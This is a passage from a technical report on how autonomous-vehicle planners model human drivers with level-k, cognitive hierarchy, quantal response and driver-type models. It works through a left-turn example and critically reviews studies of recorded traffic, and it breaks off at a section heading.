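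The outcome depends on whether the human's level is odd or even. A level-2 AV completes the turn if it meets a level-1 human but crashes if it meets a level-2 human. Two level-1 drivers both wait. In the laboratory games, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that about 32% of players were at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. If oncoming drivers had the same mix, 58% of them (levels 0 and 2) would proceed when a level-2 AV turned in front of them. Some planners therefore estimate the human's level from their driving.

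Level-k planning removes the need for the drivers to agree on an equilibrium, but the AV can be wrong about the human's level. From level 2 upwards, the AV also needs to know the human's payoffs to work out what a strategic human would do.

### Drivers who make mistakes

A planner can make the human less predictable with quantal response, the noisy rule in Fisac and colleagues' planner. The human responds to an AV action a by choosing b with probability

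P(b) = exp(λ v(a, b)) / Σ exp(λ v(a, b′)),

where the sum runs over all the human's actions b′. As before, λ is the precision parameter.

A level-1 human expects the AV to go, so yielding is worth 0 to the human and proceeding is worth −100. The human therefore yields with probability 1/(1 + e^(−100λ)). At λ = 0.03 this probability is about 95.3%, and a level-2 AV should creep, because Creep is worth 5.5 to it and Go is worth 4.8. At λ = 0.05 the probability is about 99.3%, and the AV should go, because Go is worth 9.3 and Creep is worth 5.9. The AV's best action changes from Creep to Go at λ ≈ 0.032.

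So a small change in λ determines whether the AV commits to the turn, and laboratory experiments cannot tell us which value to use. λ multiplies the payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert all their games to cents before they could estimate it. Sarkar and colleagues object that λ is a catch-all, since a low value could mean that a driver is indifferent between two options, that the driver is balancing several aims, or that the model of the driver's reasoning is wrong.

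In Fisac and colleagues' planner, the human responds to the AV's current action. In a level-k model, the human instead responds to the action they expect from the AV, so they yield with the same probability whether the AV goes, creeps or waits. Within a single decision, a level-k forecast is as fixed as the one in predict-then-plan. The AV can influence the human only over several decisions, if the model lets the human react to what has already happened.

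### Drivers who expect a mixture

A level-2 driver in the basic model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to believe. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed in 2004, a level-k driver expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If f(j) is the share of the population at level j, the AV's choice becomes

a_k = the a that maximises Σ f(j) u(a, b_j) / Σ f(j), with both sums over j = 0 to k − 1.

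Camerer and colleagues took f from a Poisson distribution, so that f(j) = τ^j e^(−τ) / j!, where τ is the average level.

On the left turn, again with maxmax at level 0, a level-2 AV expects level-0 humans, who proceed, and level-1 humans, who yield, in the ratio 1 to τ. The probability that the human yields is therefore τ/(1 + τ), which is 60% at τ = 1.5, and the AV creeps. The alternation also disappears, because every human above level 0 gives some probability to a level-0 AV that goes, and the penalty for a crash is so high that they all yield. From level 2 upwards, the AV expects between 60% and 78% of humans to yield, so it always creeps.

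Camerer and colleagues suggested a τ of 1.5 as a general-purpose guess, and other researchers have widely adopted it. *General Social Agents* (2025), for instance, uses it to predict play in 1,500 games for which there are no human data. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a much lower average, between 0.70 and 0.76 in their detailed analysis, although the introduction to their paper gives 0.51 to 0.59. At 0.73 the AV predicts that 42% of humans will yield and only just prefers creeping. At 0.55 it predicts 35% and waits. Those estimates also assume that level-0 players choose at random, which is another reason not to apply them to driving.

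### Everything rests on level 0

Since every level responds to the levels below, a mistake about level-0 drivers affects all the others. Besides maxmax, three simple rules are common:

- A random driver chooses every action with equal probability.
- An obstacle-avoiding driver stays clear of whatever is in the way, without asking what the other driver wants. In the table below, such a driver treats the other car as a fixed object.
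- A maximin driver chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Level-0 rule | Level-0 human | Level-1 AV | Level-2 AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yields half the time | Creep | Go |
| Obstacle-avoiding | Proceeds | Wait | Go |
| Maxmax | Proceeds | Wait | Go |
| Maximin | Yields | Go | Wait |

Whether the level-1 AV waits, creeps or goes depends only on the rule assumed for the level-0 driver. The AV is boldest when it assumes the most cautious level-0 driver, because it then predicts that everyone will yield and has no reason to wait.

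The human may also assume a different level-0 driver from the one the AV's designers chose. The driver from the previous section who has heard that robotaxis always brake is a level-1 human who thinks of an AV as a level-0 driver that waits, so the human's best response is to proceed. A level-2 AV built on a maxmax level-0 driver predicts that a level-1 human will yield, so it also proceeds, and the two collide.

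Almost all work on level-k models assumes that level-0 players choose at random, according to Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*. The assumption works for any game, but it implies that people are as likely to choose a terrible action as a good one. Wright and Leyton-Brown searched for something better, considering only rules that ignore how the other player will pursue their own payoffs. The best simple version combined four:

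- maxmax
- maximin
- choosing an action that could lead to the fairest outcome, meaning the smallest gap between the players' payoffs
- choosing the action that would be best if both players chose it

The combination greatly improved the predictions of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, a version of cognitive hierarchy with noisy choices. The weaker models improved most, which suggests that a poor level 0 had caused some of the difference between the models.

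The same set of rules is little help on the left turn. Fairness had by far the largest weight in the laboratory games, but by this definition a crash in which both drivers lose 100 is perfectly fair, and so is the outcome in which the AV waits and the human yields. Since either of the human's actions can lead to a perfectly fair result, the fairness rule doesn't favor either one. The last rule applies only to games in which both players have the same options. That leaves maxmax, under which the human proceeds, and maximin, under which the human yields. Driving needs a level-0 model that reflects how people drive.

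### Drivers who switch between waiting and proceeding

Sarkar and colleagues doubt that human drivers limit themselves to rules this simple, since drivers change what they do as a situation develops. Their level-0 driver is an automaton with two states, wait and proceed, and fixed rules for moving between them. The driver reacts to the positions of the cars but still counts as level 0 because it never reasons about the other driver's payoffs.

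Every driver has a personal safety threshold γ, and every available path has a safety score, as in Sarkar and colleagues' satisficing models. There are two kinds of automaton:

- An accommodating driver waits if at least one way of waiting scores at least γ, and proceeds otherwise.
- A non-accommodating driver proceeds if at least one way of proceeding scores above γ, and waits otherwise.

The paper's formula for the accommodating driver has its inequality reversed, which contradicts the paper's description of that driver. Waiting can be less safe than proceeding, for example when an oncoming car is so far into the intersection that braking would leave it in the AV's path. Within the chosen state, the driver picks a path at random, but an accommodating driver who waits, or a non-accommodating driver who proceeds, picks only among the paths that are safe enough. A driver may change from one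 automaton to the other, perhaps out of impatience, but Sarkar and colleagues don't specify when or why.

These drivers give the AV a reason to creep forward, because it can learn from when the human stops. A maxmax human proceeds whatever the AV does. A non-accommodating human also prefers to proceed, but stops once the AV's nose is far enough out that every way of proceeding falls below their threshold.

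A level-1 driver works out the threshold γ from the other driver's past moves. For each past decision, let W be the best safety score among the ways of waiting, and P the best among the ways of proceeding. If the other driver is non-accommodating, γ must have been below P each time they proceeded and at least P each time they waited. If they are accommodating, γ must have been at most W each time they waited and above W each time they proceeded.

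Suppose an oncoming driver keeps going when W = 0.6 and P = 0.5. Two seconds later the AV has crept forward, and the driver waits when W = 0.3 and P = −0.1. A non-accommodating driver would do this if γ is at least −0.1 and below 0.5. An accommodating driver would need a γ above 0.6 for the first choice and at most 0.3 for the second, so the two observations rule out the accommodating automaton, provided that the driver did not switch in between. Sarkar and colleagues consider only five values of γ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), which leaves only γ = 0.

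The result is a set of possible thresholds without probabilities, and the level-1 driver best-responds to the actions the set allows. In Sarkar and colleagues' formula, the maximum runs over both drivers' possible actions. Taken literally, this means the level-1 driver assumes the other driver will choose whichever remaining action suits the level-1 driver best. If the oncoming human might either yield or proceed, the level-1 driver goes for the payoff of 10 and gives the crash no weight.

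Sarkar and colleagues call the whole model dLk(A), for dynamic level-k with automata. They stop at level 1, partly because their equilibrium models already cover deeper reasoning and partly because, in other fields, higher levels improve the fit to human data less and less. Between them, the two automata reproduced every game the researchers extracted from recorded traffic, although the researchers could choose each driver's threshold to fit.

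### Learning the levels by trial and error

Merging requires a series of decisions, so a best response has to be a policy, which gives an action for every situation the driver might meet. Around 2020, researchers at Bilkent University computed such policies with reinforcement learning, in which software improves a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, trained highway drivers one level at a time:

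1. They wrote a level-0 rule by hand. The driver brakes if the car in front is close or getting closer, speeds up if it is far away or pulling away, and otherwise keeps the same speed.
2. They put one learning car among up to 125 level-0 cars on a simulated five-lane highway. Its reward favoured speed and a comfortable distance to the car in front, and penalised crashes and effort. A neural network learned to estimate the total future reward of each action.
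3. When training finished, the learning car's policy became level 1. They filled the road with copies of it and trained a new car among them to get level 2, then repeated the process for level 3.

Only one car learns at a time, so the method can handle crowded roads. Training each level took about 20 hours on a single computer. On one of two recorded highways, statistical tests detected no difference between the best policies and real drivers in up to 77% of the situations compared.

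In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) used the same method for merging from a ramp, then tested each policy in traffic it had not trained for. Each collision rate comes from 1,050 simulated drives.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 car | Level-2 car | Level-3 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level below the car | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Same level as the car | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

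Every policy was safest among the drivers it had trained with. Compared with that traffic, the level-1 car crashed about 14 times as often among copies of itself and 25 times as often in the mixture, where 90% of its crashes were into the car in front. As in the left turn, a best response to one level can be a terrible response to another. The problem is less severe at levels 2 and 3, though even the level-3 car crashed about twice as often in the mixture as in level-2 traffic.

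Köprülü and Yıldız's remedy was a policy that chooses every half second whether to drive as a level-1, level-2 or level-3 driver. It crashed in 1.5% of drives in the mixture. It is not clear how much of the improvement came from switching between levels, because this policy, unlike the others, had also trained in mixed traffic. The comparison did not include a policy trained on the same mixture without levels, which would have separated the two explanations.

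### Level-k inside a learned world model

Level-k reasoning has since moved into much larger neural networks. *ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on DriveLaW, which plans from camera images using a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will develop. DriveLaW plans a path only for the AV, and ReWAM adds a second network that plans for up to ten other road users within 80 metres. At each level, ReWAM gives every participant a new path that responds to all the others' paths from the level below, and it stops after a fixed number of levels.

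Ma and colleagues do not have to specify payoffs, because they train every level of ReWAM to reproduce the paths that people drove in recorded traffic. They assume that each recorded participant was best-responding to the rest, which is by definition a Nash equilibrium. The levels in ReWAM are therefore rounds of calculation that help it imitate an assumed equilibrium. They do not represent people who stop reasoning early, as Nagel's players did.

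On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, ReWAM scored 90.6 out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort combined, compared with 89.1 for DriveLaW and 90.4 for the best earlier system in the comparison. ReWAM scored 90.03 with one level of reasoning, 90.48 with two, 90.55 with three, and 90.64 with either four or five. One level was enough for more than half of the gain over DriveLaW. ReWAM also receives the labelled positions of the surrounding road users, which may account for some of the gain.

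The scores level off as the depth of reasoning increases, whereas the choice in the left-turn example alternates forever. Research on training several AI agents together helps explain why. Normally each agent adjusts its policy to the others' old policies. In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) instead recalculate each adjustment against the others' adjusted policies, and repeat this k times. They prove that the repeated calculation converges if each agent's adjustment depends only weakly on the others', and that under further conditions training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. They tested the method on a strategy video game and simulated robots, not on driving. On the left turn, a small change in what the AV expects can flip its choice from Wait to Go, so deeper reasoning isn't guaranteed to converge. In most recorded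 traffic, people probably make small adjustments to one another, which makes convergence easier.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the test scenes by how much the road users had to interact:

| Interaction | Share of scenes | ReWAM | DriveLaW | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 89.92 | 88.40 | 1.52 |
| Weak | 15.2% | 90.89 | 89.76 | 1.13 |
| Medium | 15.2% | 92.33 | 91.73 | 0.60 |
| Strong | 10.6% | 92.43 | 90.50 | 1.93 |
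| Critical | 4.6% | 88.72 | 84.13 | 4.59 |

ReWAM's gain is by far the largest in the critical scenes, as expected if it comes from reasoning about other drivers. In those scenes, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 94.2 to 96.9, and the AV also made more progress. But ReWAM gained more in scenes with no interaction than in scenes with weak or medium interaction, so part of the improvement must come from something else.

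NAVSIM also replays the recorded movements of other road users, so they do not respond to the AV's planned path. If ReWAM plans to turn because it predicts that an oncoming driver will slow down, the benchmark can show whether the recorded driver slowed, but not whether that driver would have slowed for an AV that had started to turn.

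## Driver types, and what recordings of real traffic show about them

Equilibrium and level-k planners both depend on facts about the human that the AV cannot observe, such as payoffs and depth of reasoning, and these vary between drivers. Game theorists call such hidden facts, taken together, a player's type.

Let h be the history of an encounter so far. A driver type θ is a rule that gives a probability P_θ(b | h) to each action b the driver could take after each history h. Two drivers have the same type if these probabilities are the same after every history. This definition allows infinitely many types, so researchers work with families of types that a few numbers or labels can describe.

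### Four ways to describe a driver

- A risk threshold is the lowest level of safety a driver is comfortable with. In Sarkar and colleagues' models it is γ, which runs from −1 to 1.
- Reward weights set how much each goal counts. With a weight w for safety and 1 − w for progress, an action is worth w × safety + (1 − w) × progress.
- A reasoning model is the way a driver predicts other drivers. A level-1 and a level-2 driver can have identical payoffs and still act differently on the left turn, because they expect different things of the AV.
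- A fixed response rule turns the situation straight into an action, without any reasoning about what others want. Sarkar and colleagues' two automata are rules of this sort, with a risk threshold built in.

The best-known response rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that many traffic simulators use. It sets a driver's acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)),

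where v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car in front and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The other five numbers describe the driver: preferred speed v₀, time gap T, standstill gap s₀, maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking b. A driver with T = 0.8 seconds tailgates, and one with T = 2 seconds hangs back. Rahmani and colleagues note that simple rules like this one capture large-scale traffic patterns but struggle to reproduce the variety among individual drivers.

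A type can combine several of these descriptions. Sarkar and colleagues pair five models of behaviour (the two automata, level-1 and their two satisficing equilibria) with five values of γ, which gives 25 types.

The choice of description affects what an observation reveals. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, give the example of a driver who waits to turn right while another car speeds up towards the intersection. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If the driver is best-responding with reward weights, then

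0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + 1(1 − w),

so w is at least 0.39. If the driver has a risk threshold instead, waiting is the better choice for every γ from −0.9 to 1, which is nearly the whole scale. The same wait therefore tells us something about a driver with weights and almost nothing about a driver with a threshold.

Even the first answer is only a range. The method gets a single number by picking the weights that give the chosen action the highest value. In this example it picks w = 1, which describes a driver who cares only about safety, although w = 0.4 explains the wait equally well. The 2023 paper acknowledges the general problem that different combinations of reasoning model and payoffs can explain the same observation.

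A single number may also be too little to describe a driver. Social value orientation, a common description of drivers, places them on one scale from selfish to altruistic. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that this scale lumps together selfish drivers, who care only about their own safety, and reckless drivers, who don't care about anyone's safety, including their own. On the left turn, a selfish oncoming driver yields to an AV that has already started to turn, because a crash would hurt them too, but a reckless driver may not yield.

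### One creeping car, three explanations

Suppose the AV is driving straight through an intersection, and a human driver waiting to turn left across its path edges forward by a metre. The driver may habitually accept small safety margins. It may instead be an ordinary driver getting into position to turn just behind the AV, or the driver's foot may have eased off the brake.

| Explanation | How long it lasts | Likely next move |
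|---|---|---|
| Type: accepts small margins | This turn and later ones | Turns through a gap most drivers would leave |
| Intention: will go after the AV | Until the turn is over | Holds, then turns once the AV has passed |
| Error: eased off the brake | A moment | Stops again |

The AV should slow down only in the first case, but the metre of movement looks the same in all three. One observation isn't enough to tell the cases apart, but repeated observations of the same driver are. If the driver creeps at every intersection, the natural explanation is the driver's type.

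Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, analysed an experiment in which eleven people each drove behind an automated car. The car repeated the same programme of accelerating, cruising, braking and stopping up to 12 times per person, giving 109 runs in all. Of the variation left after accounting for the situation, 75.3% was between drivers and 24.7% was between runs by the same driver. Most of the variation was therefore stable personal style, as the idea of a driver type requires.

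That last quarter does not look purely random either. When a driver accelerated more than a fitted model predicted, the deviation tended to persist. Its correlation with the deviation five seconds later was 0.57, compared with 0.22 in simulations with independent errors. A turn takes about five seconds, so a lasting deviation may look much like an intention. The experiment used one site and one speed programme, and following a car is easier than making a turn, so the 75/25 split may not hold at intersections.

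Other evidence on whether types are stable is mixed. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) reports a driver-specific measure of randomness that stays roughly constant during a drive, and finds that individual vehicles differ from one another more than AVs as a group differ from human drivers. *Towards the Safety-Relevant Dimension of Driver Behaviour* (2025) instead gives each driver a probability of being in one of two states at each moment, one of which is a "neutral" state of steady, low-risk driving, so caution is a passing condition rather than a trait. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) suggests that risk thresholds may depend on how much attention drivers can spare, in which case γ would depend on the situation as well as the driver.

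The method of fitting also affects how random drivers appear to be. Researchers often simulate a noisy driver model many times and choose the settings that minimise the average squared error against a recorded drive. Over many drives, Zhou and colleagues show, that average equals

(difference between the means)² + variance of the model + variance of the real driver.

Noise in the model can only increase the total, so the best-fitting model has none, however erratic the real driver is. In a test on simulated drivers with a noise intensity of 0.47, this method estimated zero. Zhou and colleagues prefer the energy score, which subtracts half the average distance between pairs of simulated runs, so that a model is not penalized simply for varying. With this score, the estimate was 0.38 from one drive and 0.45 from twelve. Even so, a model fitted to the 11 real drivers with this score gave prediction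 bands that were too narrow, containing 42% of new observations instead of the intended 90%.

The same ambiguity appears in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026), which fits IDM to highway recordings. Changing the assumption about errors changed how much of the mismatch was attributed to the driver's parameters rather than to temporary disturbances. The paper treats the fitted parameters as summaries that help with prediction, not as true driver traits.

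### Types with and without frequencies

A planner that knows which types exist may or may not know how common each one is. A population with known frequencies consists of a set of types Θ and a probability p(θ) for each. For any AV action a, it gives a chance of yielding:

q(a) = Σ p(θ) P_θ(yield | a), summed over all types in Θ.

A bare set has the types but no p, so the planner cannot calculate q.

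Suppose there are three types of oncoming driver. Courteous drivers yield as soon as the AV moves. Firm drivers drive past a creeping AV but yield to one that has committed to the turn. The third type expects robotaxis to brake and never yields. If the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, then 50% of drivers yield to Creep and 90% yield to Go. Creep is worth 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 and Go is worth 110 × 0.9 − 100 = −1, so the AV should creep. If the shares are instead 50%, 48% and 2%, Creep is still worth 1 but Go is worth 110 × 0.98 − 100 = 7.8, so the AV should go.

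Without knowing how common each driver type is, the AV has only a list of outcomes. Go leads to 10, 10 or −100, depending on the driver. The choice between Creep and Go depended entirely on the share of the rarest type, which is usually the hardest to estimate.

Sarkar and colleagues' robust planner assigns no probabilities to its 25 driver types. It narrows the set of types by observation, as their level-1 driver does with γ, and assumes that each driver acts according to their type throughout.

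### Twenty-five models at one intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, tested which reasoning models describe real drivers. They filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, with a drone at midday and tracked 3,649 vehicles. They built 12,526 games from the left and right turns, starting a new game every second, each covering the next five seconds. In each game a driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory that carries it out.

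They compared three families of model for the choice of manoeuvre:

- Every driver is at level 0 and uses a noisy maxmax or maxmin rule.
- Some drivers are at level 0, and the others are at level 1 and respond to them.
- Drivers play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, but make errors.

The versions within each family differ in whether drivers choose trajectories by maxmax or maxmin, and in how many trajectories they imagine for each manoeuvre another driver might make. A driver may imagine one typical trajectory, add random variations on it, or add the extremes that the lane and the manoeuvre's speed limits allow. This gives the first two families ten versions each and the third family five.

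In the equilibrium family, the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to exp(−λ × loss), where the loss is what the driver gives up compared with an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the smallest loss is used. This family fitted best, particularly when drivers considered the extreme trajectories. Sarkar and Czarnecki also fitted each model to 75% of the data and tested it on the other 25%, repeating this 30 times, and the equilibrium family generally predicted the new data best.

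The one exception was when drivers imagined only a single trajectory per manoeuvre. The equilibrium model then predicted worse than all 24 others. Perhaps a bad guess harms an equilibrium calculation more because the calculation uses the guess for both drivers' choices. Sarkar and Czarnecki advise using a level-0 or level-1 model when a planner has time to consider only one trajectory per manoeuvre.

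Their result is the best evidence from recorded human traffic for equilibrium planning, but it doesn't show that drivers coordinate as an equilibrium planner assumes. In the left turn, the human yields in one equilibrium and proceeds in the other. Both moves therefore have zero loss, and the model predicts that the human yields with probability 1/2, whatever λ is. Because the model allows either equilibrium, it can fit the data well without predicting which one the drivers will choose.

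Sarkar and Czarnecki also gave every driver the same reward weights: 0.25 for distance from other vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and 0.25 for progress. A driver who cares more about progress than these weights reflect therefore appears to be making errors. Sarkar and Czarnecki were comparing reasoning models, and they counted differences in payoffs as noise.

In the models that mix levels, drivers split roughly in half between level-0 and level-1. The paper defines α as the share of level-0 drivers but then reports α = 0.519 as the share of level-1 drivers, so it is unclear which group is slightly larger. In the left-turn example, if level-0 drivers follow maxmax and proceed while level-1 drivers yield, q is either 0.48 or 0.52, and the AV creeps in both cases.

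How closely drivers matched a model's predictions depended much more on where the car was in the intersection than on which model was used. In this study, λ is the reciprocal of the average loss, so a high λ means that drivers stayed close to a model's prediction. The average λ was between 174 and 861, depending on the model, for cars in the middle of a right turn, but only between 12 and 28 for cars preparing to turn left. All 25 models did poorly at describing the decision in this report's running example.

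### Match rates in Canada and Germany

Sarkar and colleagues' 2021 study added driver types to the comparison. It used 1,678 games from recordings of the Waterloo intersection and of intersections in Germany. The match rate is the share of games in which a model's prediction includes what the driver did. The last column gives the range, over the four groups, of the average γ needed for those matches.

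| Model | Waterloo, left (1,103 games) | Waterloo, right (311) | Germany, left (187) | Germany, right (77) | Average γ when matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | 33% | 43% | 38% | 44% | −0.20 to 0.27 |
| Accommodating automaton | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Non-accommodating automaton | 18% | 9% | 8% | 18% | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Quantal level-k (λ = 1) | 18% | 43% | 38% | 44% | −0.10 to 0.37 |
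| dLk(A), level 1 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% | −0.40 to 0.51 |
| Safety-satisfied equilibrium | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% | −0.94 to −0.84 |
| Maneuver-satisfied equilibrium | 30% | 45% | 22% | 27% | −0.70 to 0.21 |

Sarkar and colleagues conclude from the complete coverage of the two automata that they describe level-0 drivers very well. Safety-satisfied equilibrium has the highest match rates among the strategic models, followed by dLk(A), the level-1 model built on the automata.

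However, a game counts as a match if any combination of γ values for the two drivers makes the model's prediction fit. For example, if a rule had drivers yield when γ is at least 0 and otherwise proceed, we could match every driver who yielded by setting γ to 0.5 and every driver who proceeded by setting it to −0.5. The match rate would be 100%, but the rule would not have predicted any of the moves, because we chose each γ after seeing the move.

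Models that accept many actions benefit most from this freedom. In a safety-satisfied equilibrium, lowering γ widens the set of acceptable actions, and the matches came from drivers with an average γ close to −1, the bottom of the scale. Sarkar and colleagues recognize this problem and argue that dLk(A) is the more reasonable model if typical drivers have a γ between −0.5 and 0.5, but they leave the true distribution of γ to other work.

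The same argument counts against the automata, whose matched drivers had an average γ of 0.75 or more, well above that range. On Waterloo's left turns, drivers appear very cautious under the accommodating automaton (average γ = 0.82) and very reckless under safety-satisfied equilibrium (−0.84). The two models matched 82% and 69% of the games, respectively, so at least half the games matched both. Since γ differs so much between models for the same drivers, it can't be a model-independent measure of a driver's caution.

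The match rates are also not fully comparable. A quantal level-k model counted as a match only if it gave the observed behaviour a probability of at least 0.5, whereas a satisficing model only had to include that behaviour in a set. A harder test would estimate γ from the start of an encounter and predict the rest, or score the probabilities a model gives to the behaviour of held-out drivers, as Sarkar and Czarnecki did.

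At Waterloo, impatient drivers creeping forward also sometimes made it hard for Sarkar and colleagues to match left-turning drivers with one consistent γ. The problem was smaller in Germany, where the turning cars were still behind the stop line when the games began. Either the creeping drivers' tolerance for risk changed while they waited, or a threshold is the wrong way to describe their behavior.

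The 2023 paper by the same three researchers lets a driver's type vary with the situation. It estimates the weights or threshold that would explain each recorded choice, then trains a decision tree to predict them from conditions such as speed. Estimating payoffs from data improved predictions of human driving with every reasoning model the researchers used. This is a stronger result than a match rate because the tree has to predict a driver's weights or threshold in new situations. But it also means that some apparent differences between drivers are differences between situations.

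### Inferring payoffs and reasoning together

Sarkar and Czarnecki fixed the payoffs and compared reasoning models. Many other researchers assume a reasoning model and infer the payoffs that would explain recorded driving, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In both approaches, a wrong assumption about the payoffs or the reasoning model distorts the estimate of the other.

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimate drivers' reward weights and their levels of reasoning together. Their method starts with a guess at the weights for safety, comfort and progress, and calculates how a driver at each level of a noisy level-k model would act. It then estimates the probability of each level for each recorded driver and adjusts the weights to make the recorded driving more likely, repeating until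 the weights settle.

They trained the method on 30 forced merges from recorded traffic and tested it on 15 others. It correctly predicted who yielded in 93% of the test merges, compared with 73% for a version that assumed every driver reasons one step and 60% for one that assigned leader and follower roles in advance. The test was small, and these percentages fit 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions out of 15. The method's predicted trajectories were also closest to the real ones, with an average distance of 10.9, compared with 17.4 for the one-step version and 24.0 for the version with assigned roles.

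The estimated payoffs depended on the assumption about how drivers reason. When Tian and colleagues let reasoning levels vary, they estimated that merging drivers balanced safety, progress and comfort, while drivers already in the lane, who had priority, cared mainly about progress and comfort. When they assumed that everyone reasons one step, they estimated from the same recordings that drivers in both positions cared mostly about safety and comfort. An AV using the second estimates would expect drivers with priority to be much more willing to make room than the first estimates suggest.

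Tian and colleagues estimated one set of weights for merging drivers and one for drivers in the lane, so drivers within each group could differ only in their level. They also assumed that a driver's level stays constant during an encounter, but noticed that drivers seemed to compete for the higher level at the start of a merge. If so, a driver's level partly reflects this competition rather than a lasting trait.

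The order in which drivers act also bears on whether one reasoning model could suit everybody. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined 11,879 interactions from six collections of recorded traffic. They noted when each driver's speed departed from what the road alone would explain, and called two changes concurrent if they came within 0.4 seconds of each other. Where paths crossed, as on a left turn, 34% to 55% of interactions were concurrent and 34% to 53% were sequential, depending on the collection. In most sequential interactions, the order was stable.

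We would expect drivers to change speed at the same time if they choose simultaneously, as in a Nash game, while a stable order fits a Stackelberg game, in which one driver leads and the other follows. Neither pattern dominates. Li and colleagues warn that we cannot infer the drivers' payoffs or reasoning from timing, and that the driver who changes speed second may not be reacting to the first. Their result is still evidence against planners that impose one order of moves on every encounter.

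### How common each type is

The most detailed recent work on how driver types are distributed covers car-following but not lane changes or turns. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted IDM to short stretches of recorded driving by humans and AVs. They then trained a model to generate IDM parameters for a given traffic situation and a given pairing, such as a human following an AV or another human. The generated parameters reproduced the distributions of behaviour in the recordings. The model therefore estimates how common different driving behaviours are, but these frequencies depend on the traffic and on who is following whom.

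Recordings made from above an intersection usually show each driver only once, for a few seconds. *DriveDNA* (2026) avoids this limit by labelling each driver, including across different vehicles, so that researchers can separate the driver's influence from that of the car, the route and the conditions. The collection overrepresents one region and drivers who chose to install an aftermarket driver-assistance system, so it is not a random sample of the drivers an AV will meet.

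For the left turn, the closest figure to a frequency of driver types is the split between accommodating and non-accommodating drivers, about 82% to 18% at Waterloo and 92% to 8% in Germany. Sarkar and colleagues say the accommodating share is high because most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. An AV turning left instead needs to know how often oncoming drivers give up their priority.

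That number is hard to get from ordinary traffic. A driver who never yields looks the same as a firm one until somebody turns in front of them, and human drivers mostly wait for a gap. With the payoffs in the left-turn table, going beats creeping only if more than 96% of drivers yield. To be 95% confident of that, the AV's designers would need to see about 74 comparable drivers all yield to a turning car. If the payoff for a crash were −1,000 instead of −100, they would need about 750. A single refusal is enough to show that some drivers never yield.

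## Averaging over driver types and learning which one is present

Even rough frequencies of driver types are useful, because the AV can start from them and revise them as it watches the oncoming driver. The natural way to plan with these frequencies is to choose the action with the highest average reward over the types.

### The expected-payoff planner

Let β(θ) be the AV's belief, meaning the probability it currently gives to driver type θ. The planner chooses

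a* = the a that maximises Σ β(θ) P_θ(b | h, a) u(a, b),

summed over all types θ and all human actions b. At the start of an encounter, β equals the population frequencies p. When the driver then does something observable, o, the planner applies Bayes' rule:

new β(θ) = β(θ) P_θ(o | h) / Σ β(θ′) P_θ′(o | h), summed over all types θ′.

A type gains probability if it made the observation more likely than the other types did. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

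Suppose there are two types of oncoming driver on the left turn, one who will yield and one who will proceed. The belief in the yielding type is then the same as q, the chance that the human yields. Suppose also that a yielding driver eases off the accelerator in any given second with probability 0.8, and a proceeding driver with probability 0.1. The AV starts with an even belief. If the driver eases off once, the belief becomes

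0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

| What the AV has seen | Belief that the driver yields | Value of Creep | Value of Go | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 1.0 | −45.0 | Creep |
| One second without easing off | 0.18 | −2.2 | −80.0 | Wait |
| Driver eased off once | 0.89 | 4.9 | −2.2 | Creep |
| Driver eased off twice | 0.98 | 5.8 | 8.3 | Go |

Each easing multiplies the odds that the driver will yield by 0.8/0.1 = 8, so two seconds of evidence raise the odds from 1:1 to 8:1 to 64:1, and the AV commits to the turn.

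The AV learns that quickly only if it treats the two easings as independent evidence, which they probably aren't. In the car-following experiment that Zhou and colleagues analysed, a driver's deviations from a model tended to persist for several seconds. Suppose a driver who has already eased off keeps coasting with probability 0.95 if they mean to yield and 0.6 if they don't. The second easing then raises the belief that they mean to yield only to 0.93, and the AV should keep creeping. A planner that takes ten sensor readings a second and counts each as independent evidence would become certain much too soon.

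### When the human is guessing too

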